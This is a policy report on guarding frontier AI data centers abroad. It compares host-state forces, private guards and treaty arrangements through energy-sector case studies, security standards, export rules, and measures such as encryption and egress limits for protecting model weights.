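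Reciprocity helps protect embassies, but an AI site would lack this safeguard. Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, notes how well states observe the Convention. Reciprocity probably explains much of this, since a government that lets a mob into a foreign embassy puts its own diplomats at risk. A host with no data center in the company's home country would face no similar risk. The Tony Blair Institute suggests two-way arrangements, in which each country hosts something for the other. These could work between allies with large AI industries, but a country that provides only land and electricity would need another reason to honor the agreement, such as money it would have to repay if it didn't.

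## Depending on host-state forces: what they add and how they fail

Host-state forces can give a foreign data center intelligence, reinforcements and air defence, which no security company can supply. They can also arrive too late, abuse people who live near the site, or obey a government that wants what the data center holds. Gas companies have suffered when forces arrived late and have faced legal action over abuse. The dangers to model weights are still mostly projected.

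### What only the state can bring

Host-state forces can tap phones, run informers and patrol borders, which a company guarding its own site cannot do. The police can also arrest suspects before they reach the site. National intelligence services have far more people than a company can call on. Ard (2023), in *Intelligence warning in the corporate sector*, reports that the oil company BP had three analysts following political threats worldwide in 2013.

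Public officers can also stop a truck on the road and pursue raiders beyond the fence. They may lawfully have the rifles needed to stop an armed raid, though the limits on shooting to protect property still apply.

A gendarmerie can call on the rest of its force and then the army, while a security company that loses ten guards in a gunfight has few others to send. Only the armed forces can defend a site against drones like those that struck data centers in the Gulf in 2026.

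Deterrence is harder to show, because there is no record of deterred attacks. Algeria's army and intelligence service protected the country's oil and gas plants through the civil war of 1991 to 2002. Ard counts this as a success, but the companies helped by sharing a security operations center and investing in aerial surveillance. The companies dropped these expensive measures soon after the war.

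### In Amenas: an army 45 kilometres away

The Tiguentourine gas plant is in the Sahara near In Amenas. In 2013 it was a joint venture of Algeria's state company Sonatrach, BP and Norway's Statoil (renamed Equinor in 2018). The Algerian army watched a wide zone of desert around the plant from a garrison 45 kilometres away. Gendarmes ran the checkpoints, escorted vehicles and had a station at the plant. The guards at the gates were unarmed and worked for a company Sonatrach had hired, according to Equinor Industriminne, a website about Equinor's history.

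On January 16, 2013, 32 attackers reached the plant after crossing the desert unnoticed. About 800 people were there, including 130 foreigners. Keenan (2016), in *Report on In Amenas*, and the findings of a British inquest, reported by the trade news site Energy Voice, give this sequence:

- At 5:47 a.m., attackers fired on a bus that was taking staff to the airport. Its escort of 12 to 16 gendarmes, later reinforced, fought for at least 45 minutes and saved everyone on the bus.
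- Within a few minutes of the first shots, other attackers broke into the living quarters and the processing plant, which were 3 kilometres apart.
- By 6:55, soldiers from the garrison had arrived.
- On January 17, the army fired on six vehicles in which the attackers were moving hostages to the processing plant. Many hostages died.
- On January 18, the attackers set off a bomb in the processing plant, killing more hostages.
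- On January 19, the army retook the plant.

Keenan also argues that Algerian intelligence staged the attack, a theory that remains unproven, but his times agree closely with the inquest's.

The attack killed 39 foreign workers and one Algerian guard. Twenty-nine attackers died, and Algerian forces captured the other three.

The soldiers took about 68 minutes to arrive, but the barriers held for only a few minutes. Even an immediate response from the garrison would have come too late to keep the attackers out, because a convoy driving at 90 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to cover 45 kilometres.

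Reliance on the army had also weakened the barriers. According to Mullan, a security writer, the plant's planners assumed that the army would stop an armed assault and designed the physical protection accordingly. In 2009 the joint venture decided to add double fences, vehicle barriers, cameras and alarms, but it never finished the work. The plant had no reinforced steel gates or speed bumps. In 2012 managers decided to leave the vehicle gates at one entrance open from 5:45 to 6:15 every morning.

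Paul Morgan, the plant's security liaison, had warned BP and Statoil that security was slipping and that he could no longer guarantee their staff's safety. He was in one of the vehicles escorting the bus and was the first to die. By then Sonatrach was the only channel between the plant and the army, so the foreign partners could not easily check the army's promises. Ard suspects that companies also hesitate to criticize a host's forces in a written risk assessment.

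A home government can fail too. The inquest heard that British intelligence about plans to kidnap British workers in Algeria was not passed on before the attack because of an "unnecessary and unintentional" delay (Pennink, 2015, *'Unnecessary and unintentional' delay allowed Algerian terrorists to siege oil plant*).

### What Statoil's investigators found

Statoil's board appointed a team led by Torgeir Hagen, a former head of Norwegian military intelligence, to investigate the In Amenas terrorist attack. The team conducted 136 interviews and concluded that neither Statoil nor the joint venture could have prevented the attack. But it questioned how far both had relied on the Algerian army, and found that neither had imagined a large armed force reaching the plant (Equinor, *Publication of the investigation report on the In Amenas terrorist attack*, 2013).

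That seems fair to the companies about the attack itself, but stronger barriers might still have reduced deaths. A guard set off the alarm, and workers who heard it locked themselves in. According to Ard, this made many of them hard for the attackers to find. A steel gate that delayed the attackers a few more minutes would have given others time to hide.

The team made 19 recommendations on security at Algerian sites, Statoil's organization and skills, its system for managing security risks, emergency preparedness, and cooperation with others. The company promised more training and closer links between physical, personnel and IT security, which would also suit a data center. Fox News' *Norwegian report questions military security at Algeria gas facility* quotes Hagen's warning that "no military or other force" can guarantee total protection.

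Statoil resumed normal operations 19 months after the attack. By then the plant had a permanent military presence, observation helicopters and a new airport, according to MEED's *In Amenas survivor says attack was inside job*. A year after the attack, Algeria was still refusing to let BP and Statoil hire their own security there, so they continued to depend on the army, though the soldiers were now much closer.

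Having soldiers on site would not remove the risk that a rescue itself kills people. The army refused to negotiate and used helicopter gunships, and Ard thinks its fire probably killed some hostages. It is unclear whether the attackers would have released anyone if it had negotiated. A data center company should ask beforehand who would command a hostage rescue, since it will have no say once the shooting starts.

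### Soldiers accused of torture in Aceh

In 2001, villagers from Aceh, an Indonesian province then facing a separatist insurgency, sued ExxonMobil in Washington, D.C. Eleven of them alleged that soldiers guarding the company's gas operations had tortured, beaten and sexually assaulted them or their relatives in the late 1990s and early 2000s. ExxonMobil denied knowing of any abuses at the time and argued that it was not responsible, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Case profile*.

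The case took more than two decades. In July 2022 a federal judge ruled that it could go to trial, and ExxonMobil settled on May 15, 2023, nine days before the trial date, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ExxonMobil lawsuit re Aceh*. Goudsward (2023) reported in *Exxon Settles Indonesia Torture Case that Led to SEC Official's Ouster* that the terms are confidential. No jury decided whether the soldiers had done what the villagers alleged or whether the company was liable.

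The Aceh case shows that a company may have to answer in its home country for soldiers it does not command. ExxonMobil's payments to the soldiers gave the villagers a way to link them to the company, which the villagers described as having its own army.

### TotalEnergies in Mozambique

The French company TotalEnergies leads a gas project on the Afungi peninsula in Cabo Delgado, a province of northern Mozambique where Islamist insurgents operate. Insurgents attacked the nearby town of Palma in March 2021, and the company suspended the project. A unit of Mozambican forces called the Joint Task Force protected the site.

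In November 2025, the Berlin-based European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) filed a criminal complaint with France's anti-terrorism prosecutor, who also handles international crimes. The complaint accuses TotalEnergies of complicity in war crimes, torture and enforced disappearance. According to ECCHR's *TotalEnergies faces criminal complaint for complicity in war crimes* (2025), the company directly financed and supported the task force, which allegedly detained, tortured and killed dozens of civilians at the site between July and September 2021. Euronews reports that the complaint centers on what it calls the "container massacre".

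TotalEnergies "firmly rejects" the accusations, according to World Oil's *TotalEnergies reaffirms stance on security, human rights amid Mozambique allegations* (2025). It argued in a public statement that protecting the site was the job of Mozambique's own forces, as in any sovereign state, and that a memorandum of understanding governed its dealings with them. ChemAnalyst's *TotalEnergies Faces Mozambique War Crime Allegations, Categorically Rejects Them* summarizes the company's defence that the memorandum provided logistical support on condition that the soldiers respected human rights. More than 5,000 people received human rights training. The company also says its grievance system recorded no complaints supporting the allegations, and that the project asked Mozambique to investigate.

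The lack of complaints is weak evidence. Villagers who fear soldiers may not report abuses to the company that supports those soldiers. The company also presumably had fewer people nearby to hear of abuses while work was suspended.

Journalists had already asked TotalEnergies why the project kept funding the task force until 2024, after its own reports had described abuses. Their questions appear in the company's published replies (TotalEnergies, 2025). A company that stops such funding could leave its staff unprotected and armed, unpaid men beside the site, but if it keeps paying, it supports soldiers it has reason to distrust.

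The project restarted in January 2026 with many disputes unresolved, according to allAfrica's *La reprise du projet mené par TotalEnergies dans le Cabo Delgado* (2026). The French prosecutor was still examining the complaint in early December 2026, according to Martial's *Mozambique : TotalEnergies doit faire cesser les violences contre les femmes* (2026), published on an anticapitalist website. No court has ruled on the accusations.

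Martial writes that three groups now guard the site: the Joint Task Force, the Rwandan army and ISCO Segurança, a security company owned by the business arm of Rwanda's ruling party. He also describes a leaked UN-commissioned report in which witnesses accuse Mozambican soldiers and ISCO staff of rape. TotalEnergies says it did not know of this violence. If the testimony is accurate, bringing in a private company has not kept local people safe from the guards.

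Martial also argues that the authorities protect the gas installations but leave the surrounding villages open to insurgent raids. A heavily guarded data center could cause similar resentment if the police moved officers there from nearby towns.

Both cases come from regions with armed conflict, so they are weak evidence of how police would treat people near a data center in Norway or Japan. They are more relevant to a company that chooses a site for its cheap land and power and then relies on soldiers to make it safe.

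### What the Voluntary Principles ask

The American and British governments drew up the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights in 2000 with oil and mining companies and human rights groups. The Principles accept that the host government is responsible for law and order and that it may expect a company to help pay for the forces that protect its site. In return, they ask the company to:

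- examine the forces' human rights record and the risk of violence before settling the arrangements
- consult the government and local communities regularly about the effects of those arrangements, and encourage the government to make them public as far as safety allows
- press for forces that are competent and no larger than the threat requires, and for keeping out anyone credibly implicated in abuses
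- urge that officers use force only when strictly necessary and in proportion to the threat
- monitor how the forces use any equipment it gives them
- record credible allegations of abuse, report them to the authorities, press for an investigation and follow its progress.

These duties mostly require a company to make requests, because it cannot discipline a soldier or choose his commander. The Principles are not a treaty, and following them would not by itself defeat a lawsuit. Companies cite training, perhaps because it is the easiest part to count, but an outsider can learn little about what happened at a checkpoint from the fact that 5,000 people attended a class.

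A company has the most influence before it signs an agreement. At that point, it can make later payments conditional on access for outside monitors and the removal of officers who face credible accusations. At a data center, it can also store gate camera recordings on servers the guards do not control, so that a villager's complaint against an officer can be checked against the footage.

### Guards who work for the host's intelligence service

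A copy of model weights fits on a few disks, so it is easier to carry away than a gas plant's product. Guards who obey the host state can therefore threaten an AI site even if they protect it perfectly from everyone else.

Suppose an officer patrols the data center at night. He learns which technicians work late, which doors stick and how long a camera takes to turn. His superiors tell him to let in two men with toolboxes, who attach a device to a server and leave within ten minutes. The officer has used no force and stolen nothing himself, and the visit appears in the log as routine maintenance.

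Brookings lists covert access, alongside theft and sabotage, among the ways somebody could compromise an overseas AI site. It notes that intelligence services have targeted foreign telecommunications and data infrastructure for decades. It gives no example of a host state using guards to copy model weights, so the scene above is a projection from that history.

The Brookings paper, published in August 2026, is a scoping paper for a nine-month research project. It sets out the risks but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later papers. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports the project, and Google has a commercial interest in where governments let companies build data centers. The paper argues that governments should decide which work can go to which countries and under what conditions, and it does not conclude that foreign sites are unacceptable.

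### Lawful orders to open the site

The host government may not need to act in secret. Brookings warns that governments can have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates, and that even close allies' laws may not match American interests.

If a judge in the host state signs a warrant for the servers, the officers at the gate have to let the investigators in, and may carry out the search themselves. Private guards could not lawfully stop the investigators either, but they would probably call the owner first, which might give staff time to contact lawyers. Officers under orders might tell nobody.

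Many such orders would be legitimate, for example after a fatal accident. But investigators who need one customer's records may take a disk that also holds an AI company's weights. Only a treaty like Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg would restrict such searches.

### Blockade, seizure and leverage

Host-state forces that protect a data center from attackers could also block its engineers from entering during a dispute. Brookings is concerned that the high cost of moving a data center would give the host leverage over American decisions, especially in a diplomatic crisis.

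*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), modelled a 100-megawatt data center and put its revenue at nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity. A blockade that stopped the center for a month would cost the owner about that much, before any claims from customers.

They also compare a country or bloc that hosts a meaningful share of the world's AI computing to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They forecast that even a single-digit share could be enough to do real damage if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. The comparison is imperfect, because an oil exporter can sell to someone else, while a host that shut down a foreign company's servers would lose the income and might have no other operator able to run them.

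A host that took over the site would need foreign suppliers for new chips and servers, which operators replace every three to six years. Phillips-Robins and his colleagues point out that models also fall behind without updates from their developer. But the weights could still be useful for months, and perhaps much longer if they gave an intelligence service an ability it lacked. A host that wanted the weights would therefore do better to copy them quietly than to seize the building, since it could continue collecting taxes from the owner.

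### When the government changes

A company that reaches a security agreement with one government may later have to depend on another to carry it out. A new government would take over the guards, the floor plans and the list of people allowed inside. It might regard the data center as a favor to its predecessor, or as the property of an enemy. After Iran's 1979 revolution, the government responsible for protecting the American embassy endorsed its occupation.

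Security arrangements can also change without a revolution. After the In Amenas attack, Algeria's president retired senior generals, removed the head of the intelligence service in 2015 and reorganized the service the following year. A company that had relied on personal contacts in the old service would have had to build new ones.

Even a stable host country can suffer when a neighboring government collapses. The fall of Muammar Gaddafi in Libya and a coup in Mali left large areas near Algeria without effective control before the In Amenas attack. A company could miss this danger if it assesses only the host country, or if it signs a 20-year lease based on a single assessment.

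### Do hosts have too much to lose?

Supporters of foreign sites can answer that a host which betrayed one AI company would frighten off the rest. Phillips-Robins and his colleagues write that the host's stake includes taxes, construction work and skilled jobs. Investors also react to danger. By one estimate they cite, the price of war-damage insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after fighting with Iran began, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. In their model, the UAE is the most competitive of ten countries for a data center, but a long war would drop it to sixth.

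This gives a host a strong reason to defend a site against outsiders, and probably to avoid seizing it openly, but it does not guarantee that the army will arrive in time. Sonatrach owned 51 percent of the In Amenas venture, and the plant brought in about $5 million a day, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *The In Amenas Attack*. Algeria therefore had a strong commercial reason to protect the plant, but it failed to stop the 32 attackers.

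A host government's commercial interests do the least to prevent secret copying, because investors cannot punish a theft they never discover. Those interests also matter less to a government that thinks it is about to lose power or fight a war.

Another reply is that insiders are a risk in every guard force. The inquest judge cited a statement by Algeria's prime minister that a former driver at In Amenas gave the attackers information and joined the attack. Private guards can take bribes too, and soldiers sent by the home state could sell secrets to a third country. A site that replaced host-state officers with either group would still need to restrict who can reach the servers.

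Still, the host's police have reason to arrest a private guard who commits a crime by copying the weights for a bribe, but they may not investigate an officer who copies them on orders from his own country's intelligence service, because the people who would normally do so may already have the copy.

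## Who could guard a frontier AI site abroad

In countries such as the United Kingdom and Japan, a foreign AI company has to combine unarmed private guards with armed officers from the host state. In South Africa and Brazil, it can hire its own armed guards. Either arrangement works only if the armed responders reach intruders before the barriers give way.

### Delay time and response time

For physical protection to work, delay time must exceed response time. Both start at detection, and response time ends only when enough armed responders have arrived to stop the attack. One patrol car may not be enough, so response time can continue after the first officers arrive.

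If a data center's walls and doors delay intruders for 13 minutes after the alarm, armed police who are 20 minutes away will arrive 7 minutes too late. An armed on-site team that needs 3 minutes will arrive with 10 minutes to spare. The table shows the effect of other changes. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Delay time | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police 20 minutes away | 13 minutes | 20 minutes | 7 minutes too late |
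| Armed team on the site | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes to spare |
| Stronger doors add 10 minutes | 23 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 minutes to spare |
| Sensors raise the alarm 8 minutes earlier | 21 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 minute to spare |
| New police post 9 minutes away | 13 minutes | 9 minutes | 4 minutes to spare |

Earlier detection helps because barriers give police more time to respond only after the alarm is raised. If intruders get through an outer fence unnoticed, the time they spent on it does not help the police. A sensor on that fence would give police those extra minutes without a new wall.

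Stronger doors and earlier detection together give 31 minutes of delay, 11 more than the police need. That margin is slightly larger than the one with an armed team on the site, so an owner in Japan could use these measures to make up for the lack of armed guards.

A guard who spends two minutes checking a camera before calling the police loses more than the one minute that the sensors gained. Police who average 20 minutes may need 35 in heavy snow, so even 31 minutes of delay would be too short. The owner should plan for the slowest response that the police consider realistic.

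Each target also needs its own calculation, because strong inner doors protect the server hall but not a transformer in the yard.

### Guards in published security guidance

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), describes five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At level 1, the weights can be stored in an ordinary cloud provider's guarded data center. Level 3 requires frequent sweeps for intruders and at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every route from a public area to the machines. At level 4, guards and digital systems watch every route, so that even two people together cannot get in without further approval.

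Only level 5, which is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, calls for "multiple armed guards". RAND does not specify whose guards they should be, but level 3 requires the AI organization or a high-end security company to run physical security, and that requirement carries over to level 5. Read literally, the two requirements together suggest armed private guards, which a site in England or Japan could not have. But RAND presents the levels as a rough tool, not a formal standard, so the operator of a site guarded by armed police could reasonably claim to meet the same purpose.

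RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. A site abroad would have to decide which country's help to accept. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the top two levels, and some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, published a first draft of a standard for level 5 in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) bases its physical requirements on US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Under those rules, someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is accessible outside approved containers, or 15 minutes if it is locked in them. Weights on running servers seem closer to the 5-minute case.

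Police 20 minutes away would miss both limits. But the draft's physical-security controls do not require armed responders, so unarmed guards on site could meet the 5-minute limit, though they could not stop an armed raid. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier AI organizations does not reach level 5.

Other guidance is less specific about guards. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. Its four recommendations to governments concern such a standard, research funding, sharing information about cyber incidents, and Chinese components. NIST, the US standards agency, has since published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), but it covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, the building and the staff to separate work.

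*Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project, recommends federal standards for physical security at AI data centers in the United States. It also points out that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI sites abroad, or who is liable if a conflict disrupts them. An American company therefore cannot assume that the US government will protect a site if the host country fails to.

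### Physical security in US export rules

The United States can influence security at foreign data centers because many of them need American chips. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), from the US export control agency BIS, extended an existing approval program to data centers. Once BIS approves a data center, suppliers can ship controlled chips there under the terms of the approval, without a separate licence for each shipment.

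According to BIS, approval may depend on assurances from the host government, on-site reviews and commitments to "extensive physical and logical security". Applicants have to describe the physical security at every location that will hold the chips. WTTL's *Data Center Validated End User Program* gives around-the-clock monitoring as an example. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the approval letter can add security requirements for the data center. BIS could therefore in principle demand an armed response, but the company would still need the host state's permission to provide one.

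In August 2026 the regulations also contained guidelines for these applications, which CustomsMobile reproduces in *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. An applicant needs a record of meeting "established physical, cyber, and personnel security standards" or a credible plan to meet them. The requirement names no specific standard, so a company would have to persuade officials that its own arrangements were good enough.

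The guidelines may no longer apply. They use categories of approved data centers from the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 system of worldwide chip controls. A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so an applicant should check whether those categories still exist.

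The new rule mainly concerns who uses the chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. In *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, Hussain (2026) similarly proposes basing regulation between the two countries on how often and when chips are diverted.

The rule could still affect guarding in Brazil, one of five countries for which it adds licence requirements for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule exempts qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian company that built a data center for an American tenant might not qualify, and US officials could then use the licence to demand better physical security.

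Apart from RAND's level 5, none of this guidance appears to require armed guards.

### The options in eight countries

| Country | May private guards carry guns? | Who responds to an armed attack? | Is there a route to a standing armed post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No, in Great Britain | Police, though most patrol officers are unarmed | Yes, in Great Britain: Civil Nuclear Constabulary officers, with a minister's consent |
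| France | Only where there is an exceptional risk to life | Police or gendarmes | Armed guards who meet that test; gendarmes are stationed at nuclear plants, but no data center is known to have them |
| Germany | Yes, with a permit for a specific contract at an endangered site | Police | Armed guards with that permit; no known way to buy a police post |
| Japan | No, except some guards on US bases | Police, with firearms squads for serious attacks | The police decide; the owner can ask but has no right to a post |
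| India | Yes, with a gun licence, but few do | Police, or CISF officers if the site has them | Yes: CISF officers, at the company's expense, if the government agrees |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, with official approval; unclear for foreign guards | Police or the National Guard; the armed forces against air attack | Possibly the National Guard, if the government treats the site as critical |
| South Africa | Yes, through a licensed company | Private armed response and police | Yes: a contractor's guards |
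| Brazil | Yes, with Federal Police authorization | Private guards and police | Yes: a contractor's guards or an in-house service |

Whether a site can have an armed post depends on more than whether the country bans armed private guards. Germany allows them but has no known equivalent of Britain's procedure for hiring armed constables, so an owner whose contractor cannot get a permit may have no armed post.

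In South Africa and Brazil, the owner can arrange armed guards mainly by choosing an authorized contractor. In the other six countries, whether the owner can have them depends on an official's judgment about the site, the guards or the threat. A company should seek that decision before it buys the land, because if the official refuses, it might have to redesign the building to allow for a 20-minute police response.

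### Four arrangements for the same site

Unarmed guards backed by police response are legal in all eight countries and need the fewest permits. This arrangement suits a site close to armed police, or one whose owner can afford strong barriers. But the police control the response time. If the nearest station closes after the data center opens, the owner may have to strengthen a building already full of servers.

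Armed private guards can respond within a few minutes and follow the owner's orders. But if they have only handguns, they may only be able to hold off attackers who have rifles until the police come. The site also has to protect its guns from theft.

A public force paid for by the site is stationed as close as private guards would be, and it usually has better weapons and the power to arrest. It is probably the strongest protection against an armed raid. However, the owner does not choose its commanders, and the government may withdraw it. It is also the worst choice if the owner fears that the host state itself will copy the model's weights.

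Foreign guards under a treaty would reduce that danger, but negotiating the treaty could take longer than building the site. The guards would still need the host country's police as reinforcements. If the host government decided to enter by force, a small foreign detachment could do little more than delay the entry while staff erased the encryption keys.

If the company trusts the host country but expects an armed raid, the best arrangement is probably a public force at the perimeter, paid for by the site, and unarmed private guards inside. If armed police are already close, better barriers cost less than a permanent force and don't create a group of armed officers who know the building. A company that distrusts the host country enough to want foreign guards should usually build somewhere else.

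### What a host agreement should settle

Whichever arrangement the company chooses, it will need the host state at some point during a serious attack. A written agreement should cover at least these points:

- Response time: the maximum number of minutes, by day and by night, from the alarm to the arrival of a stated number of armed officers. It should also cover what happens if the police can no longer meet that time.
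- Vetting: who checks the officers assigned to the site. A host is unlikely to let a foreign company investigate its police, but it could do the checks itself and replace an officer at the company's request.
- Entry to server halls: when officers may go in. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires a continuous escort for anyone without the highest clearance, which is impossible while officers are chasing gunmen. The agreement should define such emergencies and provide for a joint inspection of the machines afterwards.
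- Command: which officer is in charge during an attack, and how company engineers can warn that officer about dangerous equipment.
- Exercises: how often the two sides practise. Some exercises should take place at night and without notice, and both sides should record the times.
- Liability: who pays if officers injure a bystander or wreck servers, or if they never come.
- Withdrawal: how much notice each side must give. The company needs enough time to find other protection or remove its weights.

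The company has few good remedies if a police force breaks its promises, since suing the host may take years and damage the relationship it depends on. Instead, the company could decide what to keep at the site based on how the police perform in the exercises. If they missed the agreed response time twice, for example, the company could move its most valuable weights elsewhere until the police improved. The host would then have a reason to keep the response fast without a court order.

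### Encrypting the weights

Encryption can reduce how long barriers need to delay thieves. If staff can erase the keys at the site within a minute of the alarm, barriers that delay raiders for 13 minutes are ample against those who want a disk of encrypted weights, even with the police 20 minutes away. But erasing the keys does not stop raiders who want to destroy the cooling plant.

The servers also have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing reduces the risk of exposing them by processing data in a protected part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. RAND wrote in 2024 that the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues reported in 2026 that the commercial products' threat models still excluded physical attacks. This gap is especially serious abroad, where the host country's agents might get time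 alone with the machines.

A limit on outgoing data protects against copying over a network. In RAND's example, a server for researchers can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the data, because a compressed or partial copy may still work. Copying a tenth would still take more than 28 years.

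A data center that serves millions of customers has to send out far more than 400 kilobytes an hour. RAND's experts argued over whether such limits on outgoing data can work without badly disrupting legitimate use. The limits are easier to apply to a site that only trains models.

### Shutting the site down remotely

A company could also design the site so that staff at home can switch off the servers or withhold the keys. A host that seized the building would then have the chips but might not be able to run the company's models.

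A remote shutdown command needs a working connection, which the people who seize the site can cut. The servers could instead be set to stop unless they regularly receive permission from home, but then a broken cable would also stop them. A shutdown also cannot recover a copy of the model that has already left the site, and it would achieve the goal of a saboteur who wants the site offline.

### Keeping the most sensitive weights at home

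The surest way to protect weights from theft abroad is not to keep them there. The company could instead use its foreign site to run older or less capable models, or models whose weights are already public. RAND points out that securing particular copies has no value once the weights are public.

Keeping the weights at home works badly for a training site, which necessarily holds the new model's weights. It would defeat the purpose if the company went abroad because it could not get enough electricity for training at home. Customers near the foreign site may also want the best model, and serving them from another continent adds delay. The November 2026 export rule removed the specific classification for AI model weights, so a company may now have more freedom to send weights abroad and more responsibility for deciding whether to.

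Besides its weights, an AI company also has valuable methods to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that these are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's knowledge, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A company that keeps its best weights at home should therefore keep its researchers and their experiments there too.

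A site that runs only public models and employs no researchers has little worth stealing except the chips and the customers' data. It still needs protection from sabotage if hospitals or ministries depend on it.
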